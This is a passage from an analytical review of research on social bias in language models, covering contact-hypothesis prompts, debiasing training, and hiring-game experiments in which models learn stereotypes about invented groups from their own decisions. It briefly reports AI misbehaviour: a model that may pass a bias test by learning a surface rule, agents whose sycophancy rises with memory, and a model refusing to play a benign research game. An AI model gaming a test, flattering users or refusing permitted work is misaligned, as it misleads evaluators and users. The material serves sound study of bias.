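|---|---|---|---|---|
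| Group A | 90% | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Cooperate |
| Group B | 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Do not cooperate |

Without the report, the model would recommend cooperating with both groups. The bad report changes the advice about Group B even though the model's underlying view of the group has not changed. It also reveals a difference between the groups that would not appear with the plain question.

The models may also have been agreeing with the user. Someone who calls a group distracting hints at the answer they want, and post-training may have taught the models to give it. Raj and colleagues could not separate these explanations from reduced prejudice, because their prompts always described contact with the group the question was about.

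One way to separate these explanations would be to leave the group out of the prompt. If a user complains about distracting classmates without naming their group, and the advice changes just as much, the group label is irrelevant to the effect. The dataset already contains something similar, since one of its 13 categories consists of made-up names for groups that don't exist. A model can't have learned a stereotype about an imaginary group, so if described contact changed those answers as much as the others, information alone could explain the effect.

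Another test would be whether the effect spreads to group members the user has not met, which did not happen with Mousa's footballers. If a user's description of good contact with deaf classmates reduces a model's prejudice, the model should also give better advice about deaf doctors or neighbours.

### Training on the approved answers

Raj and colleagues also used prompts from all three versions to train Llama 2 to give the answers that their scoring counted as unbiased. They named this method Social Contact Debiasing. In one test, biased answers fell from 41.6% to 2.4%. When the training used only questions about school and work, biased answers to questions about community life and health care almost disappeared.

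The training examples showed which answers the test would count as correct, so the model could do well just by learning to approve of friendly verbs and reject hostile ones. That rule doesn't depend on the group, so it would work just as well for groups that were missing from the training. Good results for those groups are therefore weak evidence that the model had lost its stereotypes about them.

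This table shows the rate of biased answers to the yes-or-no questions before and after training on the "likely or unlikely" phrasing.

| | No contact | Good contact | Bad contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| After training | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

After training, the model gave almost the same answers whether the contact was good, bad or absent, because the approved answer in the training examples was the same for all three versions. Training therefore removed the sensitivity to contact that had inspired the method. To find out whether the descriptions of contact contributed anything, researchers would have to train another copy of the model on the same questions and answers without those descriptions.

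Raj and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different test format, which checks whether a model relies on a stereotype when the text gives too little information to answer a question. Llama 2 answered 36.1% of the questions correctly before training and between 39.2% and 43.9% after it, depending on the training examples. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%. On the questions about disability, all eight trained versions did slightly worse than the original.

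Two years later, *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared contact with four other techniques that psychologists use to reduce people's prejudice, such as taking the other person's perspective or thinking of someone who defies the stereotype. In the contact technique, the model recalls a good interaction with a member of the group, describes it, and uses it to challenge the stereotype. Since a model has no such memories, it has to make up the interaction, which resembles imagined contact in people.

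All five techniques reduced bias in a small Llama model. Contact was among the most effective, and when training covered only gender, it carried over best to other kinds of bias, but the differences between techniques were small. The researchers attribute the improvement to what the techniques have in common. All the training examples end by rejecting a stereotype, which may matter more than which technique they use to do it. The researchers also describe earlier links between psychology and debiasing, including their own 2024 study, as "largely thematic", and they don't claim that models reduce bias the way people do.

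### German and Icelandic prompts

In *Measuring Bias in German Prompts to GPT Models Using Contact Hypothesis*, Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki adapted the questions about nationality for German and tried them on three OpenAI models. They used only the friendly questions, so a model that always said yes would score 0% instead of 50%. Out of 609 German questions in each version, GPT-4 gave 22 biased answers with no contact, none after good contact and 58 after bad contact. Out of 624 English questions, it gave 13 biased answers after bad contact and none in the other two versions.

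They conclude that the models are more biased in German. However, when the prompt described bad contact, GPT-3.5 gave 64 biased answers in English and only 30 in German. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of language, because the two sets of questions named different nationalities. The German set used large migrant groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, while the English set included groups such as Salvadorans.

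*Extending the Contact Hypothesis* (Ikae, Rafnsdóttir and colleagues, 2026) added Icelandic, questions about religion, and two more models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. Averaging its results across the five models gives these rates of biased answers.

| Questions | No contact | Good contact | Bad contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, nationality | 1.3% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| German, religion | 6.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
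| Icelandic, nationality | 1.3% | 1.1% | 12.3% |
| Icelandic, religion | 12.6% | 7.2% | 16.6% |

Good contact lowered the average rate in every row, although the rate for nationality was already low. Ikae and colleagues conclude that bad contact amplifies bias in both languages, but on the German questions about religion, four of the five models gave fewer biased answers after bad contact than after no contact.

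Between 15% and 39% of GPT-5's responses were neither a clear yes nor a clear no, depending on the language, subject and kind of contact. It never gave a biased answer about nationality in German, but it left 15% to 20% of those questions unanswered. Ikae and colleagues interpret the unclear responses as caution instilled by safety training. The limit of ten tokens per response may also have cut off some answers that began with a qualification. Declining to answer may be the most sensible response when the model is asked whether to promote Polish employees and has no information about them.

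GPT-4's Icelandic answers about nationality support the idea that models use described contact, even bad contact, as information on which to base an answer. With no contact, GPT-4 failed to give a clear answer to 46% of the questions, compared with 23% after bad contact and 6% after good contact. As a result, it recommended cooperation more often after bad contact (65%) than after none (54%), although it also advised against cooperation more often.

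### Nationalities and the size of migrant communities

If German speakers write more kindly about people they often meet, models answering in German should give fewer biased answers about the nationalities with the most residents in Germany. The table tests this by comparing the results for eight nationalities with the number of citizens of each living in the country, according to Destatis (2026), Germany's statistics office.

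| Country | Biased answers in German | Citizens living in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | 9.6% | 936,000 |
| Afghanistan | 8.7% | 450,000 |
| Iraq | 8.3% | 254,000 |
| Romania | 6.9% | 904,000 |
| Poland | 4.3% | 840,000 |
| Turkey | 2.6% | 1,520,000 |
| Ukraine | 1.8% | 1,410,000 |
| United States | 1.2% | 118,000 |

Turkey and Ukraine fit the prediction, but Syria and the United States contradict it. For the 19 nationalities with figures from both sources, the rank correlation between population and biased answers is about +0.17. It should be negative if writers' contact with a group reduces bias. With so few countries, a correlation this small is indistinguishable from zero.

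The test is also weak. Ikae and Kurpicz-Briki chose these nationalities because their communities are large, so the test includes no group that German speakers rarely meet. Citizenship is an imperfect measure of contact, since many people of Turkish origin are German citizens. Most of the Ukrainians arrived after Russia's invasion in 2022, and much of the models' training text is older than that.

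The group rates are also hard to interpret because they combine all three kinds of contact. About three-quarters of the biased answers about nationality in German came after bad contact, so the ranking mostly reflects how readily the models gave biased answers after a description of bad contact with each group. As with Group B in the earlier calculation, this may still reveal a less favourable view, but it isn't the same as how a model would answer unprompted. With no contact, the five models together gave only about two biased answers for a typical nationality, which is far too few for a ranking. The German data also contain an unexplained discrepancy, as the rates by nationality average 4.8% and the rates by model average 2.0%, although both should describe the same answers.

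Ikae and colleagues suggest that news coverage explains the ranking, because the highest rates were for countries that Germans associate with refugees and war. This explanation fits Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq better than contact does, and it is consistent with Le Jeune and colleagues' finding that stories in some languages contained more harmful associations about locally prominent minorities. But tuenews (2026) reports that about 24,000 refugees came to Germany from Turkey in 2025, almost as many as the 25,000 from Syria, and Turkey's rate was low. Ukraine was also constantly in the news. The explanation works only if German coverage of Ukrainians was more sympathetic than coverage of Syrians. That is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

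The Icelandic results look more favourable to the contact hypothesis. According to Statistics Iceland (2026), people born in Poland make up 29.9% of the country's immigrants, followed by those born in Ukraine (6.1%) and Lithuania (4.9%). Rates of biased answers were low for all three nationalities, between 3.8% and 4.2%. The highest rates were for the United States (7.1%), Denmark and Venezuela (both 6.2%), which have fewer immigrants in Iceland.

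However, each nationality received only 450 answers, so the gap between the United States and Poland is 32 biased answers compared with 19. If the answers were independent and the models viewed all ten nationalities alike, differences at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Immigration is also only one source of contact. Many Icelanders have studied in Denmark, and nearly all Icelanders know American television.

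### Religions and the effect of post-training

In Icelandic, rates of biased answers varied more by religion than by nationality. Jehovah's Witnesses and Christians had the highest rates in German, and Muslims had the lowest in both languages.

| Group | German | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 9.2% | 16.0% |
| Christians | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Russian Orthodox | 5.5% | 22.9% |
| Buddhists | 5.0% | 6.9% |
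| Jews | 4.1% | not tested |
| No religion | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| Muslims | 2.4% | 6.4% |

*Erstmals mehr Konfessionsfreie als Katholiken und Protestanten in Deutschland*, an article by the secular foundation Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, estimates that at the end of 2024, 47% of Germany's population had no religious affiliation, 45% were Catholic or mainstream Protestant, and 3.9% were Muslim. Jehovah's Witnesses, Jews, Buddhists, Orthodox Christians and several other groups together made up 4.1%. For Switzerland, the statistics office's leaflet *Religion* (BFS, 2026) gives 6.0% for Muslims and 0.5% for Buddhists.

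How often writers meet members of each group fits part of this ranking. German speakers meet many people without a religion and fewer Jehovah's Witnesses, and they meet Muslims more often than Buddhists. But they meet Christians constantly, and Christians had the second-highest rate in German. How often a group is discussed in a hostile tone fits the ranking less well, because it wrongly predicts a high rate for Muslims, who feature in many German arguments about immigration and terrorism.

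Post-training is a simpler explanation for the results on both Muslims and Christians. Developers have worked to stop models from disparaging Muslims and have had less reason to worry about Christians or small Christian denominations. Ikae and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It also fits tests of racial bias, where post-training changed answers to direct questions more than it changed associations. Asking whether to work with followers of a named religion is about as direct as such a test can be.

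Some of the answers counted as biased may not reflect a negative view of any group. In German, models gave biased answers to 14.9% of the workplace questions about religion and only 0.2% of those about community life. Because each setting had the same number of questions, the workplace accounted for about 60% of all the biased answers about religion. The questions about promotion and preferential hiring were also in this setting. A model that treats favouring Christians as unfair, but favouring a minority as acceptable, would produce a higher rate of biased answers for Christians even without a negative view of them. Another question is about adopting treatments favoured by a group's health professionals. Answering "no" for Jehovah's Witnesses could be sound medical advice, since they refuse blood transfusions.

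Of the three predictors, post-training best fits the results for religion. Salience best fits the German results for nationality, if the tone of the coverage varied as Ikae and colleagues suppose. Writers' contact fits only the Icelandic results for nationality, which chance could explain. The evidence for post-training comes from models whose earlier versions are not public. A stronger test would be to ask an open model the no-contact questions before and after post-training, and compare how much its answers about Muslims and Christians change.

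## Models that learn about groups from their own decisions

A language model comes closest to firsthand contact when it chooses between people and then learns the results. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models hire workers from four invented groups whose members were equally good at every job. Leading models soon assigned different groups to different kinds of jobs, and did so more strictly than people who played the same game. About nine in ten hires succeeded, so the bias developed from mostly good experiences. It probably arose because the models chose whom to hire, and psychologists had already studied how such choices mislead people.

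### How a false impression lasts

Suppose the members of a group succeed at a job 90% of the time, and that an employer whose first hire from the group fails never hires from it again. One employer in ten will start with a failure. These employers go on thinking the group is useless, because they never see another member at work. The rest keep hiring and arrive at a figure close to 90%. The average impression across all employers is

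0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 0% = 81%

The group therefore gets a worse reputation than it deserves, although no employer started out prejudiced or misremembered anything. An employer who tries four such groups has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of giving up on at least one of them. If every employer had to hire ten people from a group, only about one in 7,000 would see more failures than successes.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the members of a group succeed only 10% of the time, one employer in ten will start with a success and think too well of the group. But that employer will hire from it again and soon see some failures.

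*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) used this difference to explain why people often think badly of out-groups. People avoid those who made a bad impression on them, so bad impressions last longer than good ones. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people keep meeting anyway, as neighbours and colleagues do.

On this account, contact can reduce prejudice even without friendship or equal status, because people who can't avoid a colleague have a chance to revise a bad first impression. It also implies that contact should help most when people did not choose it. Pettigrew and Tropp's comparison of chosen and unchosen contact supported this only weakly at best.

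### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the mechanism with a computer game about beans. In the first experiment, 88 students saw beans that varied in shape and number of speckles, and decided whether to eat each one. A good bean added ten units of energy and a bad one removed ten, but the students learned a bean's value only if they ate it. Afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans and 61% of the good ones. Students who mistook a bad bean for a good one ate it and learned it was bad, but those who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and didn't learn it was good.

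In a second experiment, half of the students also saw the value of the beans they had refused. These students learned the good and bad beans equally well, so the earlier gap did not arise simply because people remember bad experiences better. But they still tended to judge an unfamiliar bean as bad if it was equally similar to known good and bad ones.

In a later experiment, participants heard false rumours about certain beans. Those who heard that good beans were bad mostly avoided them and kept the false belief, while those who heard that bad beans were good tried them and learned the truth. Fazio and colleagues compare this to how people pass on prejudice.

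Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, found the same gap in a small neural network trained to tell the good beans from the bad. The network made no mistakes when it received feedback on every bean. When it received feedback only on the beans it chose to eat, it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no feelings about beans, so the effect evidently requires neither anxiety nor dislike.

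### Good experiences can also mislead

A chooser can form a false impression of a group without a single bad encounter. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, simulated someone who repeatedly chooses a helper from one of four groups, all of whose members help 90% of the time. After *s* good and *f* bad encounters with a group, the simulated chooser's estimate of how often its members help is

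(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The estimate starts at 1/2 for every group. One good encounter with a group raises its estimate to 2/3 and a second raises it to 3/4, while the estimates for the other groups stay at 1/2. The chooser uses Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each group with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. It therefore tends to return to whichever group it happened to try first, and its estimates for the others stay too low. This is a sensible way to get help, because the favoured group really is reliable, but the chooser learns little about the other three.

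The researchers then had 2,005 people play a similar game for small payments. Some chose which group to deal with in each of 40 rounds, and others met the groups at random. A third set made no choices and saw the same encounters and results as an earlier participant who had chosen. Everyone then estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help, and the correct answer was always 90. The table ranks each participant's groups from best impression to worst, then averages the estimates at each rank.

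| How participants met the groups | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Saw another person's choices | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| At random | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Ranking the groups produces some gap even when encounters are random, so the last row is the benchmark. The gap between the first and last groups was 22 points for participants who met the groups at random and 32 for those who chose. It was 35 points for those who saw someone else's choices, so the lopsided set of encounters mattered more than the act of choosing. People who read one employer's account of its hires would be in the same position as those who saw someone else's choices, and so would a language model trained on that account.

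### The hiring game

*Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) added jobs to the game. The mayor of a fictional city asks the player to fill vacancies with members of four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The 20 jobs fall into four classes based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth.

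The classes let one result affect many later decisions. In the researchers' example, a manager hires a member of one group as a garbage collector, and the hire succeeds. The manager then hires someone from the same group as a doctor, who happens to be one of the few who fail. When a vet's job opens, the manager considers it similar to the doctor's job and hires from another group, and that hire succeeds. After three hires, the manager already has a reason to choose the first group for garbage collection and the second for medicine, though both groups are equally good at every job.

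In the main experiment and a preliminary model, Bai and colleagues found that choosers who learned from their own hires sorted the groups into different jobs much more than random assignment did. The human players also came to see the groups as having different characters. One player gave the Aima most of the doctors' jobs and the Reku most of the janitors' jobs, then rated the Aima as warm and competent and the Reku as neither.

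Wu and colleagues gave the same task to language models and presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. In each of a game's 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose one applicant, and learned whether the hire had earned a point. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success. The researchers ran 30 games for each model and type of prompt, with the jobs in a different order each time.

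### Measuring how strictly a model sorts groups

The stratification index measures how far each group's hires are concentrated in particular classes of job. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the shares of a group's hires that fall in the four classes. The entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

For each group, the index is 2 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy, in bits, of the group's hires across the four classes. The index is 0 when the hires are spread evenly and 2 when they are all in one class. If 70% of the hires are in one class and 10% are in each of the others, *H* is about 1.36 and the index is about 0.64. The index is averaged over the four groups and then over all the games.

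The last column of the table restates each result as a simple case in which one class accounts for the stated share of a group's hires and the other three split the rest equally.

| Who or what made the choices | Index | Equivalent share in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random fair assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
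| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly. Every leading model scored higher than people did. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human score, at 0.89 when it reasoned before answering.

A weakness of the index is that it ignores how many hires each group gets, so a high score can mean either that the model divides groups into roles or that it favours one group. For example, a model that gave 37 of the 40 jobs to one group and one job to each of the other three would score about 1.5. The favoured group would be spread over all the classes and score almost 0, while each of the others would score 2, since a single hire is always in a single class. That would be unfair to the three groups, but it would be favouritism rather than a division into roles.

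Sorting the groups into jobs also didn't lower the models' average score, since every applicant had the same chance of success and any way of choosing would earn 36 points on average. Wu and colleagues measured whom the models hired, whereas the psychologists also asked people what they thought of each group. A model could keep hiring Wekis as janitors because that had worked before, without believing that they would fail as doctors.

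### Evidence that the models learned the bias in the game

Differences between games suggest that the early results in each game, rather than existing associations with the invented names, shaped which jobs each group received. If "Aima" had sounded like a doctor's name to the models, Aimas would have become doctors in game after game. Wu and colleagues compared the jobs that the same group received in different games, using a measure that is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people. A group that did well in one game often had quite different jobs in the next.

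The researchers also gave models a single vacancy with no previous results, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. Across all 400 hires, the index was between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the model and prompt. For 400 random hires spread equally across the groups, it would be only about 0.02. The researchers point out that their results are below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that benchmark comes from games of 40 hires, and larger samples divide more evenly.

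By that stricter standard, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have started with some preferences when it answered directly. It had the highest score in this test, and its hiring patterns varied by far the least from game to game (0.30, compared with at least 0.45 for every other leading model). Part of its very high index may come from the names, or from the fixed order in which the prompt listed them. The evidence for learning within the game is stronger for the other models, and for Claude Sonnet 4 when it reasoned first.

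### Why newer models did worse

In every model family that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, released about a year earlier. Haiku's index was therefore at most about 0.22, no higher than random assignment would produce.

The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results. A weaker model may hire more evenly because it makes little use of those results, rather than out of concern for fairness. The trend is reversed on standard tests of bias, where newer models usually do better. Those tests concern real groups such as women and Muslims, which developers can train models to treat carefully, but developers can't do this for every group a model might learn to tell apart while in use.

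The newest models in the experiment came out in the first half of 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

### What reduced the sorting

Reasoning before answering lowered the index for most models, but often by too little to rule out chance. Raising the temperature also did little, apparently because more random wording doesn't lead a model to explore the other groups. At a temperature of 1.5, three of the four models tested showed no significant change, and the fourth, Qwen, still scored 0.91.

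Lower success rates helped some models a lot. If only 10% of hires succeed, a model seldom finds a group that seems good enough to keep, so it keeps searching. At that rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first but still 1.23 when it answered directly. GPT-4o did best without reasoning, scoring below the random benchmark. Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o more realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% by job, and its index rose again to 0.82.

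Giving models more information about the applicants also lowered the index. In a separate game, models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities, and the researchers added personal details to the ethnic label. The table shows the average drop.

| Details added | Fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
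| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the relevant details worked better. But the shape of a tattoo, which has no bearing on how well someone will settle in Winnipeg, helped as much as age did. Any extra detail may lead a model to link a success to something other than ethnicity. Some models may therefore have begun to sort refugees by age or schooling instead, which the index would not detect because it measures only sorting by ethnicity.

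The researchers tried three appeals to fairness: asking models to be fair, telling them in a general instruction that they valued equality, and describing the city as one that valued diversity. Each sometimes reduced the sorting, but none did so reliably, and one led Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse to play.

The most effective change was a bonus for variety. A model that had already hired *n* members of a group for a class of job received an extra

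1 / (1 + *n*)

points for hiring another. Suppose a model expects any applicant to succeed 90% of the time. Hiring from a group it has never tried for that class is then worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points on average, while hiring from a group it has already chosen three times is worth 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini hired more evenly than random assignment would, and more evenly than people who had the same incentive.

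This shows that the models could spread their hires when rewarded for it, but not that they had become less inclined to generalise from a few results. The best way to collect the bonus is to rotate between the groups, whatever one thinks of them. When Wu and colleagues changed the game so that the groups really did differ in their suitability for particular jobs, the bonus lowered the share of successful hires.

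### Contact that the learner chooses

Studies of contact often combine how many encounters people have with who decides on them, and these experiments separate the two. In the game with 2,005 players, those who chose their encounters had as many as those who met the groups at random, and each encounter had the same 90% chance of a good result. Those who chose still saw larger differences between the groups. The amount of contact therefore predicts stereotypes poorly unless we also know how the encounters came about.

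Choosing whom to meet can also produce the selection bias that complicates surveys of contact, even among people who start without prejudice. A player deals most with the group that made a good first impression, so a survey of such players would show a correlation between more contact and better opinions.

Allport specified conditions under which contact should help, including equal status and cooperation. A manager and an applicant do not have equal status, and a line of text reporting one point gives little chance for cooperation, so none of this refutes him. But a version of the hypothesis based only on how much good contact a model has had would fail here.

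Making people meet reduced prejudice only slightly in the experiments that Lowe collected, so avoidance must not be the main thing that sustains it. Other things must contribute, such as what people hear about a group from others. The models in the hiring game probably had little such influence on them, since the groups were invented and the prompt gave no information about their members' abilities. Encounters that the models did not choose might therefore correct their prejudices more easily than people's.

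In a similar experiment with human players, Bai and colleagues made two of the four groups unavailable in most rounds, so players often had to hire from a group they would otherwise have ignored. Players then spread their hires more evenly and saw the groups as more alike. Wu and colleagues did not try this with language models, although it is closer than a cash bonus to the kind of contact Allport had in mind.

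### Agents that remember

Most software that screens job applications rates each one separately and gets no information about how the people it recommended performed. A model used this way can't form a stereotype from its own hires. The risk of stereotyping from past hires arises when a company gives an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, a memory of past decisions and their results.

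There is good evidence that memory can make a model's judgements more biased. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, had six models answer 100 questions each while storing the exchanges in one of three memory systems. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark, such as a user blaming a setback on some group. After every 20 questions, the researchers asked for decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about people who differed only in a trait such as race or age. They then measured how far apart the groups' average scores were.

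With the most biased mix of questions, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 1.7 to 5.7 points over 80 questions, depending on the memory system. Remarks about one kind of group also affected decisions about others. For example, contempt for poor people led to lower scores for racial minorities. Using a second model to check retrieved memories and label the biased ones roughly halved the growth in the spread.

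However, the prejudice in this experiment came from users, so the experiment resembles described contact more than learning from one's own decisions. The results also only partly match those of the hiring game. A small Llama model absorbed less bias than larger open models, just as smaller models in the hiring game sorted the invented groups less. But commercial models such as GPT-5 mini were fairly stable, while those in the hiring game sorted people very strictly. Post-training could explain the difference, because Ma and colleagues asked about race, religion and other traits that developers already watch.

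Memory can also distort judgements that have nothing to do with groups. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents often apply what they remember about a user to unrelated tasks. Their failure rate on tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 19.3% without memory to about 37.5–44.9% with it. An agent might similarly apply its memory of one bad hire to decisions where it isn't relevant.

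Simulated workplaces offer more direct evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2025) found that agents starting from neutral conditions developed stereotypes about one another, which grew stronger over more rounds and when some agents had power over others. But *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that agents discussing familiar social groups often reached a biased consensus in their first exchange because they already shared the stereotype. The invented groups in the hiring game make it easier to tell a new stereotype from an existing one.

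Nobody appears to have studied an agent that hires real people and remembers the results. Players in the game learn the result at once, while an employer may need months to find out whether a new colleague does the job well. With such a delay, an agent would have to make many choices before the first results could influence it, although it might still draw too strong a conclusion from them when they arrived. Real applicants also come with more information than a group label. The game's prompt may encourage sorting, because it lists the jobs on four separate lines, one for each class, and includes a note that jobs may need different skills.

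The variation between games could limit the harm such agents do. If a thousand companies each ran an agent with its own memory, the agents would probably form different stereotypes, and an applicant whom one company rejected could try another. Stereotypes from training text are harder for an applicant to avoid because every copy of a model has them. Agents that shared one memory would also share their mistakes, as would models that a developer retrained on the record of their past hires. That record would contain no results for the people they had rejected.

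People who use AI could be especially vulnerable to this kind of learning, because many of them hide it. For example, suppose an agent commissions 100 AI-assisted reports from freelancers, and 90 are good. Twenty of the freelancers disclose their AI use, and 18 of their reports are good. The other 80 don't disclose it, and 72 of their reports are good. If the agent investigates every bad report and discovers the AI use, its memory will contain 18 good reports and 10 bad ones that it knows were AI-assisted. It will then estimate that AI users succeed 64% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.
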